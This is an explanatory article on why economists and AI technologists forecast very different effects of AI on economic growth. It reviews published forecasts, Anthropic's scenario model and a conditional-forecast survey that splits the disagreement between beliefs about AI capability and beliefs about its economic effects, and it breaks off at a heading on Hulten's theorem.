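# Why economists and AI technologists forecast different economic effects from the same AI

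## The two views and the steps from a capable system to a larger economy

Economists and AI technologists have published very different forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth. The forecasts range from AI adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade to the economy growing by 30 percent a year. The United States has long grown by 2 to 3 percent a year, so its growth would barely change under the low forecasts. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would be almost fourteen times larger after ten years.

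Most of these numbers reflect one of two expectations. On the friction-heavy view, slow adoption, institutions and bottlenecks will keep growth near historical rates even if AI becomes highly capable. A friction is anything that delays or prevents the use of an existing capability, such as a licensing rule. A bottleneck is a task or input that people still need and cannot easily improve, so it limits output even after AI has taken over the work around it. On the capability-first view, businesses will put sufficiently capable AI to work quickly, and growth will rise far above historical rates. Both views distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do at a stated cost and reliability, from deployment, which is its actual use in production.

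### The published forecasts

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Several come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Academic economists wrote others, among them Daron Acemoglu of MIT; Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek; and Korinek with Donghyun Suh. The largest forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

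| Forecast | Annual figure in Cunningham's list | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | US total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP |
| IMF (2025) | 0.2 | Productivity in Europe |
| ECB (2025) | 0.29 | Total factor productivity in the euro area |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity in G7 countries |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity |
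| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | US labour productivity |
| BIS (2024) | 2.5 | GDP |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Productivity and output |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | Whole growth rate of GDP, if AI automates all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 30 | Whole growth rate of world output by 2035 |

Cunningham's other three entries are all below one point, so ten of the fourteen forecasts put AI's addition to growth at 1.5 points or less. Unlike the others, the two very large entries give the total growth rate rather than the part AI adds, and they come from models in which AI eventually automates most or all work. A model's output also doesn't always match its author's opinion. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the Epoch AI model's lead author, as saying he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

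People in the AI industry have mostly published their growth forecasts in essays and interviews. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collect the best-known forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30 percent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read Douglas as predicting growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase also fits slower growth, since three doublings in a decade would take about 23 percent a year.

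### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth, in these forecasts, is the yearly change in GDP after removing inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and TFP growth is the part of output growth that does not come from adding labour or capital. If an insurer buys more computers and its staff then settle more claims per hour, labour productivity has risen. TFP has risen only if the staff settle more extra claims than the added computers account for.

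A forecast of AI's economic effect can be less than half as large if it measures TFP instead of GDP. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model of the US economy for Anthropic and ran it to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI. In the extreme run, TFP ends up 13.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, while GDP ends up 32.4 percent higher. GDP rises more mainly because more productive technology attracts investment, which makes the capital stock over 50 percent larger than it would be without AI. Acemoglu's 0.07 and the BIS's 2.5 would therefore be closer if both measured GDP.

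A growth forecast alone does not show how the gain is divided between workers and owners of capital. That also depends on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the model, puts the labour share at about 60 cents of each dollar of US output. In the extreme run it falls to 45 cents, but the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, and 45 percent of the larger economy is about 60 percent of the smaller one. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive the whole gain.

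Percentages are also easy to misread. A rise in growth from 2 percent to 3 percent is an increase of one percentage point, or 50 percent. Yearly rates can also be confused with totals over several years. Goldman Sachs and Penn Wharton both give a figure of 1.5 for AI, but Goldman Sachs means 1.5 points of extra productivity growth every year for a decade, which compounds to roughly 15 percent, while Penn Wharton means a total of 1.5 percent by 2035. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek at 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.71 percent with Korinek's yearly rate of 18 percent. When both are yearly rates, the gap is well over 200-fold.

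### A higher level and a higher growth rate

A technology can make an economy larger once, which economists call a level effect, or make it grow faster on a lasting basis, which they call a growth effect. The two are easy to confuse because growth also rises while a level effect is taking place.

The forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek includes both a one-time rise in the level of productivity and faster annual growth. They suppose that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and that such work makes up about 60 percent of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a level effect of 18 percent, which they spread over ten years. Without AI, productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year would raise output per worker by about a third in twenty years. The level effect lifts that increase to nearly 60 percent. They then add one percentage point to the annual growth rate,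 reasoning that more productive researchers and engineers also invent more. With both effects, output per worker nearly doubles over the twenty years.

An economy's yearly growth rate is its total growth factor raised to the power of one divided by the number of years, minus one. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, because 2 to the power of 1/15 is 1.047. One that becomes ten times larger in 15 years grows by 16.6 percent a year. Moll and Imas calculated the second figure in response to talk of people becoming "10 times richer in 15 years". Nolan reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) that they also said the same pace would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years.

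The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes similar calculations in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). US output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. At that rate it doubles every 35 years. Doubling it within a decade, as Japan did after the Second World War, takes about 7 percent a year. Barak also estimates that if AI took over all cognitive labour, which he puts at 30 percent or more of GDP, and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by about 42 percent. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 3.5 percent a year, but the extra growth would then stop unless AI also sped up invention or moved into other work. Growth of 30 percent a year therefore requires more than automating today's cognitive labour.

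### One insurance claim, from capability to GDP

To settle a routine claim for a broken car windscreen, a claims handler reads the form, checks the policy, compares the photographs with the garage's estimate, approves the payment and writes to the customer. Suppose this takes an hour and costs the insurer $40.

Before AI can affect GDP through this task, a system has to be able to do it reliably. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that staff may still have to check all of a model's work even if the model is right 99 percent of the time. The two views disagree about when AI will be reliable enough. Some on the friction-heavy side believe that the way current AI systems learn will keep them unreliable at long and complex work for at least another decade. Others on that side no longer make this argument. Moll and Imas think the explosion in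 capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they still do not expect double-digit growth.

The insurer then compares costs. If the system costs $1 a claim and a handler needs ten minutes to check the result, handling the claim costs less than $8 and the case for AI is strong. If the check takes fifty minutes, the insurer saves less than $6 a claim, which may not cover the cost of installing the system. Acemoglu's forecast assumes that within ten years firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the tasks that AI could affect. Barak notes that the price of any given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year, which is a reason to expect a higher share. At that rate, the price of the system soon stops mattering, and human checking and installation make up most of the cost.

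A profitable system can still go unused. In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek told NPR that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it will have no economic impact. Adoption can also be partial. An insurer may buy the system and use it only for windscreen claims, or only for claims below $500. Korinek and colleagues therefore measure adoption by counting individual performances of a task rather than firms. Census surveys found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, but the model starts by assuming that workers use AI in only 10 percent of the cases where it could help, because firms that have adopted AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time.

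Next the insurer has to rearrange the work. If a claim that AI assesses in a minute still waits four days for a supervisor's signature, the customer notices no difference. The insurer has to decide which claims need a signature, who is responsible for a wrong payment, and how the new system exchanges records with the old one. Much of the friction-heavy case is about adoption and this kind of reorganisation, which its supporters expect to take decades across a whole economy. Supporters of the capability-first view reply that the savings are large enough to make firms reorganise faster, that new firms can start without the old procedures, and that AI can do part of the reorganising, including the paperwork that regulators require.

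If AI drafts each decision for a claims handler to approve, it helps the handler do the job. If it settles claims alone, it does work that people were paid to do, which is called labour substitution. Suppose a department of sixty can now manage with fifteen. Making claims cheaper to process does not increase the number of broken windscreens, so the other forty-five people need different work, inside the company or elsewhere. Capability-first forecasts often assume that AI will soon do much of that other work as well. On the friction-heavy view, people keep moving into jobs that AI does badly, as workers have done after earlier waves of automation.

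The effect on GDP depends largely on whether those forty-five people find other work. If they do, the country has the same settled claims plus whatever they now produce. If they stay unemployed, output hardly changes, although the insurer makes more profit or charges lower premiums. Customers will spend what they save on premiums on other things, and growth then depends on whether AI can also help produce more of those. Official statistics may miss part of the gain, such as faster payouts at the same price. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada in which the US "AI economy" grows by 2,000 percent a year but is hard to see in GDP.

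### The same steps as numbers

Korinek and colleagues turn these steps into quantities that a reader can change: the share of work tasks that AI can affect, the share of cases in which people use it for those tasks, the productivity gain from each use, and the share of uses in which AI replaces the worker.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
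| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in each case | about 35% | about 57% | more than double |
| Share of use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest run leaves the economy about ten months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The growth rate at the end of the extreme run, if it lasted for 15 years, would produce the tenfold rise that Moll and Imas consider so unlikely. (The paper's 15.4 percent is a continuously compounded rate, and equals about 16.6 percent in the ordinary sense.)

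In the model, the rise in productivity depends on the first three quantities multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them holds down the result. If AI becomes as capable as in the extreme run but people use it as rarely as in the modest one, the product falls from 0.24 to 0.08, and about two-thirds of the productivity gain disappears. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore have forecasts that differ by that much only because they expect different levels of use. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities rise, how fast they spread and how large the gains are.

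The three runs are illustrations, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The runs leave out robots and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs. In them, AI adds very little by speeding up research. Even in the extreme run, the stock of ideas ends less than one percent higher than it would be without AI. Many technologists would dispute that result most of all, since they expect AI that improves AI to drive the acceleration. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme run was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest run already understated what the data show.

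### Who holds which view

The two views only partly follow profession. Acemoglu and Korinek are both academic economists, but Acemoglu's forecast is the lowest in Cunningham's list and the one Korinek co-wrote is the second highest. Korinek now leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, and Tawil groups him with Amodei among those who take seriously the possibility of a rapid collapse in demand for human labour. Korinek's growth figures, including the 18 percent figure, are scenarios rather than predictions.

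Tawil's review places two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on the cautious side with Acemoglu. They expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that he expected AI to blend into the existing trend of about 2 percent growth. He also thought that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, were a decade from working properly. Within two months, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* from 80,000 Hours, he had tried newer coding agents and called their effect on programming an earthquake. He had changed his mind about what AI could do, which someone can do without changing a growth forecast.

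Several people hold that combination of views. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI but suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years, about twice the usual rate. According to Nolan, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume. The American public tends to agree. In a survey of 10,980 adults for Anthropic's model, the median respondent expected AI to match professionals on six of eight cognitive tasks by 2030, some of them very hard, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do.

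Forecasts by employees of AI companies also vary more than the best-known quotations suggest. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5 percent, about half a point above the usual official and private forecasts. A median can hide a minority who expect far more, so the result does not show that Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent is unusual in the industry. But it does mean that whether someone works at an AI company is a weak predictor of what they expect.

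A single growth figure also combines a belief about how capable AI will become with a belief about what an economy would do with it. Acemoglu's 0.07 and Epoch AI's 30 reflect different assumptions about both. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts effectively assume AI will get no better than it already is. If he is right, much of the dispute is about AI rather than economics. To separate the two beliefs, forecasters have to assume the same AI capabilities.

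## What forecasters say when they all assume the same AI

A conditional forecast estimates what would happen if a stated scenario came true. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Ezra Karger and his co-authors, reports conditional forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents spent an average of eight hours on it. Of the AI experts, 27 work at AI companies and 25 work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks.

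### Three levels of AI in 2030

Respondents read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030.

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Automated laboratories make rapid advances with human assistants, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
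- **Rapid progress.** AI matches or surpasses the best people at most work. No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it, and it can finish years of research in months or even days. It can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, while robots do housework and the most demanding factory jobs without guidance.

An ability counted only if some AI system could do the work about as reliably as professionals do, at a computing cost no higher than a professional's salary for the same time. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use the AI in each one.

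Respondents then estimated the chance that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match to the state of the world. Economists on average gave 39 percent to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate and 14 percent to rapid. AI experts gave 38, 46 and 16 percent. Superforecasters put rapid progress at 13 percent, and the public at 18 percent.

In the survey, economists and AI experts had almost the same average expectations about AI's capabilities. Kevin Bryan, a University of Toronto economist and one of the survey's authors, told the podcast Justified Posteriors that he sees no real gap between economists and AI lab staff on technical forecasts, and only a small one on economic forecasts. He also described a visit to an AI lab where computer scientists asked a group of economists how much AI would add to productivity through 2030. The economists answered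 less than 1 percent a year. When asked why, they said they agreed with the computer scientists about the technology.

### The forecasts with and without rapid progress

Respondents gave an unconditional forecast for each outcome, based on everything they believe about AI and the economy, and a separate forecast for each scenario. The table shows the median answers.

| Outcome | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
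|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–29, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth, 2025–29, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth, 2045–49, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP growth, 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| TFP growth, 2025–29, unconditional | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| TFP growth, 2025–29, rapid progress | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
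| TFP growth, 2045–49, unconditional | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| TFP growth, 2045–49, rapid progress | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030, unconditional | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2030, rapid progress | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Labour force participation, 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

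When economists assume rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s rises by one percentage point, to 3.5 percent. That would be strong growth for a rich country with an ageing population, and by 2050 it would make the economy about 25 percent larger than in the unconditional forecast. But the United States has grown that fast before, averaging about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts' median is higher, at 5.3 percent, but no group's median is close to 30 percent. At 5.3 percent, the economy would double in a little over 13 years, compared with 20 years at the economists' rate.

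The gap between economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts widens when both groups assume rapid AI progress. For 2045–49, their unconditional forecasts differ by half a percentage point, and their rapid-progress forecasts differ by 1.8 points. If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do, assuming the same AI should have narrowed the gap. About a third of the 1.8-point gap also exists under slow progress, where economists expect 2.0 percent growth and AI experts expect 2.6 percent. The other 1.2 points arise because AI experts expect rapid progress to raise growth more, relative to slow progress, than economists do.

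The two groups give the same median forecast for TFP growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, 2.5 percent, and AI experts expect slightly fewer people in the labour force. The higher GDP growth that AI experts forecast would therefore have to come mostly from more capital, such as data centres and robots. This inference is rough, because the median answers to separate questions do not have to add up. But it fits many respondents' written comments that AI needs so much investment that much of its effect will appear as added capital rather than TFP.

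Differences in expected use of AI do not seem to explain the gap either. Under rapid progress, economists expect generative AI to assist in 24 percent of US work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. AI experts expect 60 percent in 2050. Economists thus forecast less growth from about the same amount of use. But the question covered only hours in which a person works with AI, and the groups may well disagree about how much work AI will do alone.

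Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Economists expect it to fall to 55.0 percent by 2050 under rapid AI progress and to 59.2 percent under slow progress. The 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million. Most of the fall under slow progress reflects ageing and other trends that have little to do with AI.

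Individual respondents were also very unsure. Besides a middle forecast, they gave a low one, with a 10 percent chance that growth would fall below it, and a high one, with a 10 percent chance that growth would exceed it. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the median economist's low forecast was 1 percent and the high forecast was 7 percent.

### The reasons economists wrote down

Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, and many compared AI with electrification. Some expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit growth. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

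Economists also cited trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration, which have little to do with AI and would reduce growth in every scenario. Their unconditional forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how much they expect AI to affect growth. One economist started from 2 percent growth for 2025–29 because productivity growth has slowed and immigration has fallen, then forecast 3 percent with moderate AI progress and 4 percent with rapid progress. Rapid progress adds two points to this economist's forecast, although 4 percent growth would not be unusual by the standards of the past century.

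Medians also don't show some extreme expectations. For the late 2040s, the same economist entered 20 percent growth as the best case and a 100 percent fall in GDP as the worst, to represent at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A superforecaster also entered a 100 percent fall, citing a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence, if developed, would cause human extinction.

### Splitting the disagreement into parts

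Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much of the disagreement about growth comes from different beliefs about AI and how much from different beliefs about its effects. They used variance, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The calculation has four steps.

1. They fitted a bell curve to each respondent's low, middle and high growth forecasts. They did this once for the unconditional forecasts and once for the forecasts under rapid progress.
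2. They worked out what each respondent must expect if progress is slow or moderate. An unconditional forecast should be the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by probability. Someone who expects 2.5 percent growth overall and 3.5 percent under rapid progress, and who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, must expect 2.25 percent otherwise.
3. They pooled everyone's curves into one distribution. To draw a growth rate from it, one picks a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a value from that forecaster's curve. Likelier scenarios come up more often, and a forecaster who gives a scenario a higher probability counts for more within it.
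4. They split the variance of the pooled distribution into parts. Total variance always equals the average variance inside a set of groups plus the variance of the group averages, and they applied this rule to scenarios and then to forecasters.

Some answers were inconsistent and implied a negative variance in step 2, which is impossible. The researchers excluded these answers, removing 7 percent of economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 and 22 percent of AI experts'.

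| Source of variance in GDP growth forecasts | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

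Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, while disagreement about how capable AI will be accounts for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The same pattern holds for the late 2040s and for AI experts.

A hand calculation shows why the scenarios account for so little of the variance in forecasts. A scenario that has probability *p* and changes growth by *d* percentage points contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. Rapid progress has a 14 percent chance and adds about one point to growth, so it contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12. The standard deviation of the pooled forecasts is 1.494 points, so the total variance is 2.23. Dividing 0.12 by 2.23 gives about 5 percent, in line with the 4.9 and 0.3 percent in the table.

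The 0.3 percent can be checked in the same way. Half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7 and 20 percent, which suggests that a typical answer is about 8 percentage points from the average. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, an economist who thinks it is 8 percentage points more likely should forecast 0.08 of a point more growth. Squaring 0.08 and dividing by 2.23 gives 0.3 percent. Economists disagree much more about effects, and those who assume the same scenario typically differ from the average by about 0.6 of a point.

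The result hardly depends on how much economists disagree about AI progress. Suppose 14 percent of them were certain of rapid progress and the other 86 percent were certain it would not happen, which is the most they could disagree without changing the average. Disagreement about capability would then account for the whole 5 percent, still much less than the 16.1 percent from disagreement about effects. Disagreement about capability has so little influence on the GDP forecasts because economists expect capability itself to have little effect on GDP.

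The same method can give the opposite answer when forecasters think capability has a large effect on GDP. Karger and colleagues include an invented example with two forecasters. One expects growth of 8 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance. The other expects 6 percent and 2.4 percent, and gives it a 10 percent chance. Disagreement about capability then accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about effects for only 3 percent. With the economists' other answers unchanged, disagreement about capability would become the larger of the two if they expected rapid progress to add at least roughly seven percentage points to growth.

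Splitting the economists in half by how likely they consider rapid AI progress requires no fitted curves, but the results are less clear. For 2025–29, the half that considers it more likely has a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6 percent, against 2.2 percent for the other half. When both halves assume rapid progress, the order reverses, with medians of 3.3 and 3.5 percent respectively. For the late 2040s, however, the half that considers rapid progress more likely also expects more growth from it, 4.0 percent compared with 3.3. Beliefs about AI's capabilities and their effects may therefore be linked over the longer period, though each half has only about thirty economists.

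### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Tom Cunningham, who compiled the list of published forecasts, concluded from them that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He considered three economic questions less important: how much AI affects the economy now, how fast people will adopt it, and how easily its services can replace human ones. The survey quotes this view and rejects it.

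Both conclusions can be right about the forecasts they describe. Cunningham compared published forecasts that assumed very different AI. Karger and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Acemoglu's scepticism is partly compatible with the optimism of the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. But their survey includes many people who have not published a growth model, and Cunningham's explanation does not explain their forecasts well. The median economist adds only one percentage point to forecast annual growth when assuming AI that can outperform the best human workers.

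Cunningham's explanation also works better for the people with the highest expectations. If someone thinks very capable AI would raise growth to 15 percent, their growth forecast depends heavily on whether they expect such AI to arrive. Two people who both expect that effect could have very different forecasts just because one expects the AI in 2028 and the other in 2045.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys a standing group of experts every month, provides a partial test. In February and early March 2026, it included a shorter version of the same questions. Its 54 economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Its AI experts gave 23 percent, compared with 15 percent. Economists' median unconditional growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5 percent in both surveys. This is consistent with the hand calculation, in which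 an extra ten percentage points of probability should add only about 0.1 of a point to growth. The two samples contain different people, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind.

The panel's forecasts for the late 2040s had a similar gap. If AI progress is rapid, its economists expected 4.0 percent growth and its AI experts expected 6.0 percent. Its 51 computer scientists expected 5.5 percent.

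If AI has progressed faster since these surveys, the unconditional forecasts would go out of date sooner than the conditional ones. Someone who now thinks rapid progress is twice as likely should give that scenario more weight, but has no reason to change their growth forecast for it.

### What the scenarios do and do not hold fixed

Respondents read the same description, but they could still imagine different AI. Each scenario combines research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the text mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Someone who leaves out the robots assumes less capable AI and will probably forecast less growth. The calculation counts the resulting difference in forecasts as disagreement about economics, although some of it is disagreement about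 AI. The researchers think the effect is small because most departures went in the same direction.

The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. One respondent may picture AI that barely meets the description, while another pictures AI that passed it in 2028 and kept improving. AI that costs as much as a claims handler meets the cost condition but saves an insurer nothing in wages. AI that costs a hundredth as much also meets it, and could change the whole business. The scenarios also don't specify how many such systems could run at once, which matters a lot if AI is to replace workers across an economy.

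Combining slow and moderate progress in the calculation also hides some disagreement about capability. Half of the economists put the chance of slow progress between 17 and 60 percent, but their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 are only 0.6 percentage points apart, at 2.0 percent under slow progress and 2.6 percent under moderate progress. Separating the two scenarios would therefore move roughly 1 or 2 percent of the variance into disagreement about capability, which is several times the published 0.3 percent but still far below the figure for disagreement about effects.

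A bigger problem is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast runs from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, mostly before AI reaches the level described. Even someone who expected such AI to transform the economy at once could reasonably forecast only a small rise in average growth over those five years. The forecasts for 2025–29 are therefore weak evidence about how such AI would affect the economy.

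The forecasts for 2045–49 avoid this problem, but by then the scenarios no longer specify what AI can do. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 whatever happened before 2030. Another wrote that we can infer very little about AI in 2050 from AI in 2030, except a minimum level of capability. If most respondents thought like this, their growth forecasts for the three scenarios should converge over time, but the medians do not. Among AI experts, the difference between the median forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios grows from 1.4 percentage points in 2025–29 to 2.7 in 2045–49, and among economists it grows from 1.3 to 1.5.

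A five-year growth rate can also miss a boom that has already ended. An economist who forecast 2 percent growth for 2025–29 explained that AI would raise growth mostly while industries were adopting it. If industries adopted it from 2040 to 2045, growth could be much lower in the following five years, even though the economy would be far larger. This is again the difference between a level effect and a growth effect. A forecast of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s could come from someone who expects AI to have little effect on the economy, or from someone who expects most of its effect to come before 2045.

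### Who answered, and what they saw

Karger and his co-authors invited 4,866 experts. About 3 percent completed the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for their group. The response rate was much higher among superforecasters, 38 of 54. People who agree to spend eight hours on questions about AI and the economy may have different views from those who don't.

The economists who took part were younger, more likely to be European and less likely to be widely cited than those invited. Only two of the 69 came from the pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues corrected for some of these differences by giving more weight to experienced and North American economists. The correction lowered economists' median forecast for 2045–49 under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, which widened the gap between economists and AI experts from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage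 points.

The researchers did not reweight the AI experts, and only 47 of them gave usable growth forecasts for the late 2040s. The 95 percent confidence interval for their median forecast is 3.5 to 7.0 percent, compared with 3.0 to 4.0 percent for economists. The survey is good evidence that AI experts expect somewhat more growth than economists do, but it doesn't show precisely how much more. Nearly half of these AI experts are also policy researchers, so their answers are an imperfect guide to opinion inside AI companies.

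Respondents saw a chart of past US growth while they made their forecasts, which may have drawn their answers towards the historical rate. Karger and colleagues suggest this as one reason the forecasts are lower than those of some people in the industry. Respondents also saw the average probability that an earlier expert panel gave each scenario, including 22 percent for rapid progress. This could have made their probabilities more alike and so reduced the measured disagreement about capability. That reduction could not have changed the main result much, because even the greatest possible disagreement about capability would account for only about 5 percent of the variance.

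The researchers also asked experts to reconsider answers that looked inconsistent or unusual, and removed some that remained inconsistent. This step lowered economists' median forecast for 2025–29 under rapid progress from 3.5 to 3.3 percent.

Few respondents held the most extreme views. Bryan put Acemoglu at about the 1st percentile of the sample and Amodei at about the 99th, and called neither representative. In the pooled distributions, the researchers treated growth above 10 percent as 10 percent, so that a few very high forecasts would not dominate the variance. But capability matters most in the forecasts of people who expect such high growth. The results therefore describe typical opinion better with the cap, but they describe the argument between the best-known sceptics and optimists less well.

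### The differences inside each group

AI experts disagree with one another much more than the typical AI expert disagrees with the typical economist. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the middle half of AI experts' growth forecasts runs from 3.1 to 10.0 percent, compared with 3.0 to 4.5 percent for economists. At least a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10 percent or more, about what Amodei has suggested.

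About 23 percent of economists forecast growth of at least 5 percent a year for 2025–29 under rapid progress, compared with 36 percent of AI experts. These economists' median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress is 46.6 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for the other economists. Only 15 of the faster-growth economists gave usable answers to both questions, but the gap is wider among superforecasters, with medians of 30 and 59 percent. Respondents who expect the most growth from AI thus tend to expect it to replace many more workers.

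The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, looked separately at the fifth of respondents with the highest unconditional growth forecasts. Its summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that many of them expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population and political instability. Economists with lower forecasts also named research as the area where AI could add most to growth. They differed over how much it would add and how soon the results would reach the rest of the economy.

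## Counting affected tasks: how one formula gives small and large forecasts

Published growth forecasts usually include the calculation behind them, which survey answers need not do. Five of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's list use essentially the same formula, multiplying the estimated share of today's work that AI will affect by the estimated cost saving on that work. Their results range from 0.07 to 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, mostly because the forecasters put different numbers into the formula.

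### Hulten's theorem

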